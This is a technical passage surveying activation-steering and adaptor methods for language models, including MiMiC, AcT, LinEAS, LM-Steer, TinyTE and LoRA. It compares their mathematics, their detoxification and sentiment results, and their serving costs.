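At d = 4096, a covariance matrix has 8,390,656 distinct entries. Once their mean is subtracted, 100 activations span at most 99 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,997 others. Σ_s^(−1/2) then doesn't exist, so the MiMiC formula can't be computed.

The usual fix adds a small constant to the variance in every direction. This makes the formula computable but doesn't supply the missing information. In directions that neither sample reaches, the two adjusted covariances are equal and A changes nothing. With 100 source and 100 target activations, A therefore differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most 198, so fitting a full matrix produces only a low-rank edit. That edit is also badly estimated. If the source sample misses a direction where the target sample has a variance of 1, an added constant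 of 0.01 can make the map stretch that direction about tenfold.

The estimate improves slowly with more data. By a standard result in random matrix theory, 8,192 independent examples would still give estimated variances ranging from about 0.09 to 2.9 when every true variance is 1. Recording every token instead of one per text gives more activations, but tokens from the same text are far from independent. Compressing the activations first is more practical. In the biography test, Singh and colleagues reduced Llama 2 7B's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 768 before fitting.

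Abdullaev and colleagues also judged full covariances too noisy to estimate, and used several translations instead. Their method, CHaRS, clusters the source and target activations, pairs the clusters by optimal transport, and shifts each activation by a mixture of the cluster translations that gives nearer clusters more weight. In *One Vector or Many*, Makarov (2026) found that the translations, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference in means, so CHaRS can differ from a fixed vector only as much as the mixture varies from token to token. At the default settings, the mixture varied so little that CHaRS was statistically equivalent to adding the mean difference at every layer in all eight tests of toxicity and perplexity.

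Makarov then built a more selective version with 32 clusters. At high strength, toxicity was 37–39% lower than with the mean difference on Gemma 2 2B, and 51–61% lower on Granite 3.1 2B. But an almost constant shift computed from the same clusters also gave 14–30% lower toxicity than the mean difference. Part of the gain may come from finding a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently.

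### One line per coordinate: activation transport

Treating every coordinate separately avoids the covariance matrix altogether. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, do this with a method called activation transport, or AcT. Optimal transport is simple in one dimension: the smallest source value goes to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. AcT sorts both lists, pairs the values by rank and fits a straight line through the pairs:

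a′ = ωa + β, with ω = Σᵢ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σᵢ ãᵢ² and β = m_b − ωm_a

Here ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values minus their means, m_a and m_b. If the source values are −1, 0 and 1 and the target values are 1, 3 and 5, then ω = 4/2 = 2 and β = 3, the same map as in the MiMiC example. The formula printed in the AcT paper divides by the sum of the squared b̃ values, which would give a slope of 0.5 here, but least squares requires dividing by the sum of the squared ã values.

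AcT fits the maps in layer order. After fitting the first layer's map, the engineer runs the model again with that map in place to collect the second layer's activations as they will occur. At inference, a strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the original and mapped activations. For example, if the map sends h = 1 to 5, λ = 0.5 gives 3. When the aim is to suppress an attribute, AcT also leaves any value outside the range of the source examples unchanged.

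Rodríguez and colleagues also tested Mean-AcT, which fixes every slope at 1 and so only shifts activations. Learning the slopes made almost no difference to toxicity. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Gemma 2 2B produced it 4.2% of the time without steering, 0.54% with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with the full map. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 5.8%, 1.38% and 1.35%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, learning the slopes added 0.9 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama.

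The full map's clearest benefit was a more predictable steering strength. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven everyday concepts, using 700 sentences with each concept and 700 without. The full map worked best at λ ≈ 1, as the theory predicts. At that strength, a judge model found the concept in a median of 87% of the outputs. Mean-AcT worked best at λ ≈ 2.5, a value an engineer would have had to find by search.

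### Training the lines jointly: LinEAS

AcT fits its maps layer by layer, accounting for earlier edits but not for an edit's effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which uses the same map, ω ⊙ h + b, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, but trains the maps for all layers together. Its loss compares the steered source activations with the unsteered target activations at every layer. For each coordinate, it sorts both lists and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. LinEAS therefore needs gradient descent, but its only data are two unpaired sets of texts.

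The main test used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Fitting took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for AcT. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic on TET, a set of 2,546 difficult prompts. The last column shows results for a LoRA adaptor trained by reinforcement learning for 5,940 seconds. The adaptor had a large advantage because its reward came from the same classifier that scored the outputs.

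| Model | Unsteered | ReFT | AcT | LinEAS | LoRA with reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 6.6 |

LinEAS clearly beat AcT only on Gemma, where it also had twice as many parameters. On the two Qwen models, the difference was within the variation between runs. Both methods did little damage to the models, whose accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about a point or less. ReFT did more damage, especially to DeepSeek-7B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.5 to 51.6. A trained low-rank edit like ReFT's may need more sentences than were used here.

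In the same test, adding the difference in means at every layer wrecked the models' general abilities, but the test used a single fixed strength. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) used the best strength for each method within a shared limit, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3%. LinEAS then left 9.8% of outputs toxic on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, against 13.7% for the difference in means. The difference in means did better on the other two models, with 4.5% against 6.5% on Gemma 2 2B and 14.2% against 15.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. AlphaSteer, whose parameter count grows with d², also beat the difference in means on only one of the three models.

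Deciding when to steer mattered at least as much as the form of the map. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added a gate to each layer's edit, similar to the one Hsu and colleagues tried, and trained it to recognise toxic-looking activations. Within the same limits, the gate lowered toxicity for both methods on all three models, to 4.0%, 2.3% and 12.8% with LinEAS and to 8.6%, 3.5% and 9.8% with the difference in means.

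Joint training also allows a penalty on the parameters, which can push most slopes to exactly 1 and most shifts to 0, leaving most coordinates unchanged. On Qwen-7B, LinEAS kept its effect on toxicity while editing only about 1% of the coordinates, and perplexity and MMLU accuracy both improved. Jointly trained maps also combine better. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for concepts such as "elephant" and "night" and applied two at once. Both concepts appeared in 19% of outputs with sparse LinEAS maps, 1.3% with AcT maps, and 17% when the prompt asked for both instead.

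### How "affine" and "low-rank" overlap

The two terms describe different properties, so an edit can be both. Any affine map can be written as

h′ = h + Mh + b, with M = A − I

where I is the identity matrix. The map is affine whatever M is, and it is a low-rank edit if M has low rank. A itself usually has full rank in either case, since most of the activation passes through unchanged. LoReFT is affine, with M = Rᵀ(W − R), whose rank is at most r. At d = 4096 the maps compare as follows:

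| Map | Rank of M | Numbers to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0 | 4,096 |
| LEACE, two classes | 1 | 8,193 |
| LoReFT, r = 1 | up to 1 | 8,193 |
| LoReFT, r = 4 | up to 4 | 32,772 |
| AcT and LinEAS | up to 4,096 | 8,192 |
| MiMiC | up to 4,096 | 16,781,312 |

AcT and LinEAS store one number fewer than a rank-1 LoReFT, yet their M can have full rank. Its rank is the number of coordinates whose slope differs from 1. But M is diagonal, so no coordinate can influence another, and these methods cannot make some rank-1 edits. For example, erasing the direction (1, 1) in two dimensions replaces (x, y) with ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2), where each new coordinate depends on both old ones. A diagonal map can double every coordinate, but the M for that edit is the identity, which has rank d.

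A coordinate-wise map therefore works well when source and target differ in the means and spreads of individual coordinates, while a low-rank edit works well when they differ along a few directions that each combine many coordinates. A map can be both. For example, a sparse LinEAS map that rescales 41 of a layer's 4,096 coordinates is also a rank-41 edit whose directions are coordinate axes.

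## Steering at the output word embeddings: the LM-Steer method

Han and colleagues introduced LM-Steer, which attaches at the end of the model, where the model multiplies the last activation by the output word embeddings. No attention or MLP block comes after it, so one can calculate its effect on the next word exactly. Most of the tests used GPT-2, a 2019 model family, and the results below are mainly of historical interest. The mathematics applies to any model that scores words by a dot product.

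### One matrix, applied to the embeddings or to the activation

LM-Steer replaces each output embedding e with

e′ = e + εWe = (I + εW)e

where W is a trained d-by-d matrix and ε is the steering strength. The word's new logit is the dot product of the last activation h with e′. Moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other transposes it, so

h · (I + εW)e = ((I + εWᵀ)h) · e

Changing every embedding in the vocabulary therefore has the same effect as changing one activation just before the logits. Han and colleagues' code changes the activation, which takes less computation and leaves the embeddings intact. Many models use one table for both input and output embeddings, so overwriting it would also change how the model processes its input.

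The toy model with the words "good" (1, 0) and "bad" (0, 1) shows both views. Let Wᵀ be the same rank-1 matrix as before, which sends h = (1, 2) to (2, −2). With ε = 0.5, the activation becomes (2, 1) and the probability of "good" rises from 0.27 to 0.73. With ε = −0.5, the activation becomes (0, 3) and the probability falls to 0.05. In the embedding view, ε = 0.5 changes "good" to (1, 0.5) and "bad" to (0, 0.5). Their dot products with the original h are 2 and 1, the same logits that the activation (2, 1) gives with the original embeddings.

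### The 0.2% figure, and whether W has low rank

Han and colleagues report that each style requires parameters equal to 0.2% of the model's total. That is the size of a full matrix, without any low-rank saving. GPT-2 large has d = 1280, so a full matrix has 1280² = 1,638,400 parameters, or 0.2% of the model's 762 million.

The public code does store W as a product of two matrices, like a low-rank adaptor, but it uses a rank of 1,000, so LM-Steer as published is not low-rank in practice. For GPT-2 large, the two matrices hold 2 × 1280 × 1000 = 2.56 million numbers, more than the full matrix would. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768, so a rank limit of 1,000 has no effect.

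An engineer can make LM-Steer a low-rank adaptor in practice by choosing a smaller rank for its steering matrix. With an embedding dimension of 4096, for example, rank 64 would take 524,288 parameters per attribute instead of 16.8 million.

### Training on positive and negative text

Training maximises the probability of positive examples under the model with +ε, and of negative examples under the model with −ε. Both use the same W:

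maximise Σ log P_(+εW)(positive text) + Σ log P_(−εW)(negative text)

Han and colleagues set ε to 0.001 during training. The value is arbitrary, since only the product εW matters and W can grow to compensate.

This objective has a flaw when all the examples come from one kind of source, such as film reviews, because W can't make the model more review-like in both the positive and negative directions. So Han and colleagues add a second matrix D, a "dummy" steer, whose sign stays the same. They train on positive text with W + D and on negative text with −W + D, and D absorbs what the two sets share. Since both matrices can vary freely, this amounts to fitting one matrix to each set and taking W as half the difference, much as a difference-in-means vector subtracts one average from another. Adding D doubles the number of trained parameters to about 3.3 million, although generation needs only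 W.

The LM-Steer runs took 1,000 optimisation steps on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Training could take even less computation, because nothing before the last activation depends on W. The engineer can run the frozen model over the training texts once, save the last activations and fit W to those. If W is a full matrix, the objective is also concave, because each word's log-probability is a linear function of W minus a convex one, so any local optimum is global. Factoring W into low-rank matrices removes this guarantee.

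W can be trained on only one kind of text. *UniDetox* (2025) trained it on toxic text alone, then steered away from toxicity with a negative ε. The best steering strength differed between models, so the study searched from 0.1 to 2 times the training value for each.

### What a fixed vector would do at the same place

Adding a fixed vector w to the last activation h changes the logit of a word with output embedding e by w · e. This change is the same in every context, so the vector acts as a fixed table of bonuses and penalties for words. With LM-Steer, the change is ε(h · We), which depends on the context through h.

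The difference matters for a word like "cold", which is praise for a beer but a complaint about soup. A blacklist shifts the word's score in the same direction in both reviews, while LM-Steer can raise it in one and lower it in the other, provided the last activations differ along a direction that W uses.

Han and colleagues go further and prove that an LM-Steer exists for moving between any two distributions over texts of limited length. But the proof assumes that they can also design the model's activations and embeddings, with enough dimensions to index every possible beginning of a text, so it doesn't show that such an LM-Steer exists for a given frozen model.

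### Detoxification results on GPT-2

Han and colleagues trained the detoxification adaptor on online comments with toxicity labels. Their test had the same format as MiMiC's, with 25 continuations per prompt. They used ε = 0.005. The table gives the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, and the estimated probability of a score above 0.5. Diversity is the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct.

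| Method | Model size | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 117M | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| DExperts | 762M | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| MuCoLa | 762M | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.9 | 0.82 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 762M | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 | 0.85 |
| Soft blacklist | 762M | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 | 0.81 |
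| LM-Steer | 117M | 0.296 | 0.129 | 36.9 | 0.86 |
| LM-Steer | 345M | 0.215 | 0.059 | 43.6 | 0.83 |
| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 | 0.84 |

DExperts and MuCoLa are older methods that steer with extra models or classifiers during generation. LM-Steer has the lowest toxicity in the table, but its lead over DExperts may be partly an artefact of how toxicity was scored. In the MiMiC study, Singh and colleagues measured 0.39 for unsteered GPT-2 large and 0.21 for DExperts, far below the table's values. Han and colleagues report 0.364 for unsteered GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Most likely, the older rows use scores from an earlier version of Perspective API, which its operator updates. If so, LoRA's 0.365 is hardly an improvement on no steering.

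The soft blacklist is the most informative comparison because it shows how much LM-Steer gains from depending on context. On the large model, LM-Steer's toxicity probability was 0.089, compared with 0.154 for the blacklist, but its maximum toxicity was only 0.021 lower and its perplexity was ten points higher. The blacklist's lower perplexity somewhat overstates its quality, since repetitive text is easy to predict and the blacklist's output was the least diverse in the table.

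Human judges saw a much smaller difference. Four students compared 50 outputs from LM-Steer with outputs from each of three alternatives. Against unsteered GPT-2, they judged LM-Steer's text less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19.0%, with ties in the rest. If each student judged all 50 pairs, those figures are 49 and 38 comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most continuations of harmless prompts are harmless even without steering, so a test of this size has little power to detect an effect.

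The method removed less toxicity from larger models. Han and colleagues report a maximum toxicity of 0.208 for the steered Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 0.328 for the one with 2.8 billion, though the smallest model's perplexity of 86 means its text was poor to begin with. On GPT-J, steering lowered maximum toxicity from 0.364 to 0.265 with no loss of fluency.

They also reduced the training set to 30 examples. Maximum toxicity was still 0.322, a respectable result for so little data, but fluency suffered. Achieving a good balance between low toxicity and fluency took more than 3,000 examples. This fits the counting argument about flexible edits, because 30 short texts leave most of the 1.6 million parameters undetermined, and those parameters can take values that make ordinary text worse.

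There is little later evidence on LM-Steer. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) still uses the GPT-2 figures for LM-Steer as its baseline. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) compares LM-Steer with steering along features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features. Steering along one feature at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero and beat LM-Steer, but only at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5. On GPT-2, constant steering at strengths of 1.5 or higher left hardly any fluent output.

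### Sentiment results

For sentiment, Han and colleagues trained on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and tested on positive, neutral and negative prompts. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated positive, so the first two columns of numbers should be high and the last two low.

| Method | Towards positive: neutral prompts | Towards positive: negative prompts | Towards negative: positive prompts | Towards negative: neutral prompts |
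| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 50.0 |
| DExperts, large | 94.5 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 3.8 |
| Soft blacklist | 86.4 | 25.6 | 73.7 | 14.3 |
| LoRA | 26.9 | 7.2 | 57.7 | 20.1 |
| LM-Steer, medium | 95.4 | 57.0 | 52.3 | 7.1 |
| LM-Steer, large | 90.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 8.0 |

LM-Steer was better than DExperts at turning negative prompts positive and worse at the reverse. Dependence on context clearly helped here. The blacklist did worse on every measure, and when steering towards positive text its perplexity was 99, compared with 41 for the large LM-Steer. Diversity fell from 0.84 without steering to 0.78 with steering.

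The LoRA row provides little evidence about how well LoRA works, because something in that setup had gone wrong. Training towards positive sentiment made outputs for neutral prompts less positive than no training did, and perplexity rose above 150.

A strong prompt also limited what the adaptor could do. Across ten GPT-J prompts for favourable reviews, 94.0% of outputs were positive without steering. Positive steering raised this to 97.2%, and negative steering lowered it only to 82.8%.

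### Epsilon as a dial

The user can change the steering strength without retraining by setting ε to a different positive or negative value, then sampling as usual. As with a steering vector, the change in the logits is proportional to ε, but the change in the probabilities is not.

Han and colleagues tried eight steering strengths on separate development prompts. Raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.002 lowered maximum toxicity from 0.542 to 0.473 and added 0.3 to perplexity, while raising it from 0.007 to 0.008 lowered maximum toxicity only from 0.320 to 0.306 and added 2.2 to perplexity. They chose 0.005, where maximum toxicity was 0.370. The large model scored 0.249 at the same setting in the main test, so these figures are useful only for showing the trend.

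The LM-Steer paper's sample sentences also show that the steering control is imperfect. At a steering value of −0.005 the output is an insult to the reader, at 0 it is praise for a car product, and at 0.003 it is the same question repeated, which is harmless but off the subject.

Generation with LM-Steer took 1.24 times as long as with the unsteered model, compared with 1.98 times for DExperts and 270 times for the method of Dathathri and colleagues. The extra 24% is probably overhead in the code, since one multiplication by a 1280-by-1280 matrix per token adds very little to the model's computation.

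### Reading W for the words it affects

A singular value decomposition splits W into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. Each piece has a strength s, a direction u that it compares with the activation and a direction v that it compares with the embeddings. It changes a word's logit by

ε · s · (h · u)(v · e)

This piece most affects the words whose embeddings have the largest dot products with v, positive or negative. For the toxicity adaptor, the lists for the two strongest pieces contained insults such as "stupid", "idiot" and "loser". Other lists were harder to interpret. One contained "shadows", "slippery" and "winds", and another mixed "bombed" and "destructive" with "Republicans" and "Jeb".

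The procedure makes these lists look more toxic than they might otherwise. Han and colleagues kept whichever end of each direction Perspective API scored as more toxic, and they discarded three directions that matched mainly symbols and non-English tokens. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the pattern comes from this selection. The lists also leave out u, which determines the contexts in which a word becomes more or less likely. Still, politicians' names on a toxicity list suggest that an adaptor may be suppressing a topic along with the insults.

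The adaptor can also help identify which words in an existing text carry the attribute. Han and colleagues calculate how much steering increases each token's log-probability, then search for the short span with the largest total increase. In one toxic sentence, the method picked out "hypocritical idiots".

### Moving an adaptor to another model

To reuse W in a second model, Han and colleagues first fit a matrix H that maps the second model's embeddings e′ to the first model's, e ≈ He′, on about 4,000 words that both vocabularies share. They assume that H maps the activations as well, h ≈ Hh′. Then

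h · We ≈ (Hh′) · W(He′) = h′ · (HᵀWH)e′

so HᵀWH is the steering matrix for the second model. An adaptor from GPT-2 large reached a maximum toxicity of 0.307 on the smallest GPT-2 and 0.308 on the medium one. Training directly on those models gave 0.296 and 0.215, so the transfer cost little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

The assumption about activations is the weak point, because it holds only if H roughly preserves lengths and angles. Suppose the second model is a copy of the first with every embedding halved and every last activation doubled. Its logits are identical, so W should work unchanged. But the fit gives H = 2I and the formula gives 4W, which is four times too strong. Han and colleagues had to cut ε to a tenth of its usual value after a transfer because generation became unstable. They attribute this to the imprecise mapping between embeddings, but a mismatch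 of scale may also have contributed.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) supports the general idea by transferring steering vectors between models whose output embeddings align. The steering strength again had to be adjusted, and the GPT-2 toxicity tests used a factor of 20 for three model sizes and 4 for the largest.

### Adding two adaptors

Two adaptors combine by addition, as ε₁W₁ + ε₂W₂, and their changes to the logits add exactly. The attributes of the generated text can still affect each other. Han and colleagues could shift both sentiment and toxicity when they varied them together, but changing one also affected the other, since negative text tends to be more toxic.

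They showed this in a single plot, without comparing it to another method. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) call such evidence anecdotal in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They test combinations that a program can check, such as an answer in German of 70 to 90 words. They train one input token for each requirement and another for "and". These tokens handled new combinations better than the existing methods in the study, including LM-Steer. An engineer who needs two attributes at once should therefore test the sum of the adaptors, even if each works well alone.

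### What an edit at the last layer cannot reach

Given the same text, a model steered with LM-Steer and an unsteered model compute the same thing in every block and differ only in how they score the next word. LM-Steer can therefore influence later sentences only through the words it has already led the model to choose, whereas an edit at layer 10 also changes what later blocks and later tokens receive.

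W can therefore use only what the last activation already contains. This is enough to swap "awful" for "delightful", but W is less suited to attributes that depend on planning. Han and colleagues name sentence structure and persuasion by logical argument as likely limits.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers a model's choice among software tools with either a difference-in-means vector or output-embedding directions. The output-embedding directions worked better near the end of the model, and the difference-in-means vector worked better in earlier layers. Some tools, such as get_weather and get_news, share their first token, so that token's output embedding can't be used to choose between them. An edit at the last layer can change the choice only where the names diverge, while an edit at an earlier layer can change it before the name begins.

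### TinyTE: a shift at the other end of the model

Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, edit the input embeddings instead. Their method, TinyTE, adds one trained vector b to every token's embedding before the first layer:

e′ = e + b

The vector b has d parameters (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B), and setting b = 0 recovers the original model. Adding a fixed vector at the output only shifts each word's logit by the same amount in every context, much like a word blacklist. If the vector is added at the input instead, every block processes it together with the text, so its effect on the output can vary with context.

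The table compares TinyTE with prompt tuning, which adds one trained token to the input, and with LoRA, which had 14 to 23 million parameters here. Summarisation is scored with ROUGE-L and Czech-to-English translation with BLEU-4, both of which measure overlap with a reference text.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Prompt tuning | TinyTE | LoRA, rank 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, summarisation | 21.6 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.1 |
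| Gemma 2 2B, translation | 6.0 | 25.1 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, summarisation | 23.1 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, translation | 13.0 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summarisation | 22.5 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 19.7 | 29.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |

These gains are large for a vector of only a few thousand numbers, but much of the translation gain probably comes from a change in output format. Unsteered Gemma needed more than seven corrections per word of the reference translation, which is possible only if its outputs were far too long. TinyTE reduced this to 0.6 per word. The model may have learned to give the translation and stop, rather than to translate better.

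The method works less well on long inputs, perhaps because the shift disturbs every token and the errors accumulate. With Gemma, the summarisation score fell from 36.2 on the shortest articles to 27.7 on the longest. Tavares and colleagues therefore tried a gate that shifts fewer dimensions as the input grows, which raised the score on the longest articles to 29.2. They also report that TinyTE performs worse on inputs unlike the training data and doesn't help very small models.

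The main experiments cover tasks rather than attributes such as sentiment, so they don't show how well an input shift would control tone. Training an input shift also takes more compute than training LM-Steer, even with far fewer parameters, because every update to b requires gradients through the whole frozen model.

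## Choosing between weights and activations, and where to attach the adaptor

LM-Steer and TinyTE attach at the two ends of a model. Most adaptors attach in between, where an engineer can change either a weight matrix or the activation that comes out of it. The two kinds of edit can have the same effect on the text, but they differ in how much compute they take to run, how easy they are to switch off and what information they can use.

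### LoRA and merging

Nearly all of a transformer's weights sit in matrices that take an activation x and return xW, with x written as a row of numbers. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path beside it:

y = xW + αxAB

A has r columns and B has r rows. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those to a vector that is added to the output. (With activations written as columns, as in the first section, the same product is BA.) Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so an untrained adaptor changes nothing. Here α is the steering strength, but Hu and colleagues use it for a constant that they set once before training, don't tune, and divide by r.

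Since x multiplies both terms, they combine:

xW + αxAB = x(W + αAB) = xW′

The engineer can compute W′ once, save it and discard A and B. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. In the two-word toy model, let W be the identity matrix, let A select the second coordinate and let B multiply it by (1, −1). Then both rows of W′ are (1, 0), and the activation (1, 2) becomes (3, 0), as it does when the adaptor runs separately.

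An activation edit normally stays outside the weights. The program running the model applies it as an extra step, which can be skipped to switch the edit off. The edit's strength can also differ between users, or even between tokens, whereas an adaptor merged into the weights applies to every token at one strength. Hu and colleagues recover the original weights by subtracting the adaptor's low-rank product, but in the 16-bit arithmetic that many models use, adding and then subtracting can lose digits, so it is safer to keep a copy of the original weights.

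Some activation edits can also merge into the model's parameters. A steering vector added to a matrix's output is a bias, a constant that many neural networks already have there. Adila and Cooper show that a LoReFT edit of the MLP's output amounts to a low-rank change to the MLP's last matrix plus a constant vector. An input-dependent edit of the residual stream has no such matrix to merge into, because part of the activation there has bypassed the block. An engineer can also keep LoRA's A and B matrices separate from the weights and switch them off as easily as an activation edit.

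### The cost of serving many adaptors

Merging an adaptor into the model's weights suits a service with one fixed attribute. With 100 attributes, merging would require storing 100 full models. Hu and colleagues estimated that this would take 35 terabytes for GPT-3, while one model with 100 separate adaptors would take 354 gigabytes.

An adaptor kept separate from the model's weights adds computation for every token. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, estimates the extra multiplications per token at roughly r times the sum of the matrix's input and output sizes, where r is the adaptor's rank. The median rank among the 7,051 public LoRA adaptors in that study was 16. At that rank, an adaptor on a 4096 × 4096 matrix adds 131,072 multiplications per token, less than 1% of the 16.8 million for the matrix itself.

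The real slowdown can be far larger, because graphics processors handle many small, different jobs badly. *LoRazor* (2026) measured the time to generate one token for each of 256 simultaneous requests. When the number of different adaptors in the batch went from 8 to 128, this time rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds with Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds with Mistral-7B. Part of the cause was that the software reserved room for all 256 requests for every adaptor, although each of the 128 adaptors had only two requests on average. Reserving only the room needed cut the adaptors' running time by about 28%.

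Rank also affects speed when adaptors share a batch. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that the batch's speed depends on the largest rank present, so one rank-128 adaptor can slow down requests that use rank-4 adaptors. The relative overhead is also higher when the base model uses low-precision numbers, according to *EpiLoRA* (2026).

Adaptors also complicate caching. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and a service can reuse them across requests that begin with the same instructions. Results stored under one adaptor are generally wrong under another. But an activation edit after layer 10 leaves the stored results for the first ten layers valid, and an edit applied only to newly generated tokens leaves all the stored results for the prompt valid.

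Activation edits are also applied in fewer places, so they have fewer parameters. Rank-8 LoRA on all seven weight matrices of a Llama 3.1 8B layer has 655,360 parameters, ten times as many as a rank-8 edit at the end of the layer. But even a small edit adds delay if the processor must finish it before moving on. In 2021, Hu and colleagues found that bottleneck adaptors slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% to 30% on single short requests and by only 2% to 3% on large batches.

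Published speed figures are a poor guide to how much an adaptor will slow a particular service. Kliukovkin found 27 papers that compared their systems with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, but they used the name for at least five different set-ups. The reported gains ranged from a few percent to a factor of 57.9. The engineer has to measure the slowdown on the service's own mix of requests.

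### When a weight update acts as a steering vector

A rank-1 LoRA has a single column a in A and a single row b in B, so it adds

α(x · a)b

to the matrix's output. If x · a is nearly the same number c for every input, the adaptor adds αcb each time, which is a steering vector.

This can happen easily because many language models have a few directions along which activations are very large and nearly constant. Suppose one coordinate always lies between 47 and 53. An adaptor can divide this coordinate by 50, which gives a number between 0.94 and 1.06, and multiply b by the result, so it adds b to within 6%. An engineer could write a known steering vector into the weights this way without training.

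Trained adaptors sometimes learn to add essentially a single direction, even when their rank allows more. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model learns something that none of its training examples states. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options in made-up scenarios, without calling the options risky, and then tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking. The adaptor was a rank-64 LoRA on the last MLP matrix of a single layer. They collected the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adaptor used essentially one direction, although its rank allowed 64.

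Cosine similarity ignores length, and Wang and colleagues also ignored its sign, so their measurement shows that the adaptor's shifts lie along a common line, but not that the shift is constant. They therefore replaced the adaptor with a fixed vector along that line that had the same length as the average shift. On a task where the model had to identify a hidden numerical function, the fixed vector matched LoRA at early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on every task where LoRA succeeded. So when an adaptor uses one direction, training a vector directly is more likely to work well than extracting one from the adaptor.

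A LoRA of higher rank is a sum of such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore interprets A as a set of detectors and B as the steering directions they switch on. This extra control can help when a vector isn't enough. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, vectors sometimes did slightly worse than full training on mathematics, and LoRA closed the gap in most cases.

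An activation edit can also be written as a weight change, but only for one input at a time. If an edit adds δ to an activation x, the next matrix returns (x + δ)W, and the rank-1 weight change xᵀδW/‖x‖² would produce the same result for that x. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to show that its activation edits correspond to LoRA updates that depend on the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues) likewise treats fine-tuning, LoRA and activation edits as dynamic weight updates within one framework. This is useful for theory, but the weight changes can't be merged into the model because they differ for each activation.

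### What each attention matrix can do

An attention block has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, s_ij, which say how strongly token i draws on token j. The value matrix W_V determines what each token contributes, and the output matrix W_O writes the mixture to the residual stream:

output at token i = Σ_j s_ij x_j W_V W_O

A rank-1 update to W_O adds a multiple of a fixed vector b, and a rank-1 update to W_V adds a multiple of bW_O, which is also a fixed direction. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, proves for a simplified attention block that both kinds of update keep all shifts in the residual stream on one line, whatever the data.

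The result for the value matrix is weaker in real attention blocks, which have several heads, each with its own attention weights. One value update can reach many heads, and each head scales its own part of b by a different amount, so the total change can vary along as many independent directions as there are heads. An update to the output matrix acts after the heads' results are combined, so its effect still lies along a single line.

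Query and key updates instead change the attention weights, so the shift is Σ_j Δs_ij x_j W_V W_O, a mixture of what the tokens in the text contribute. In "The soup was cold and the waiter was", such an update might make the last word draw more on "cold". In another sentence it would draw on another word, and the shift would have a different direction. The workshop paper proves that the direction depends on the context. In its experiments, value and output updates produced exactly rank-1 shifts, while the shifts from query and key updates spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect.

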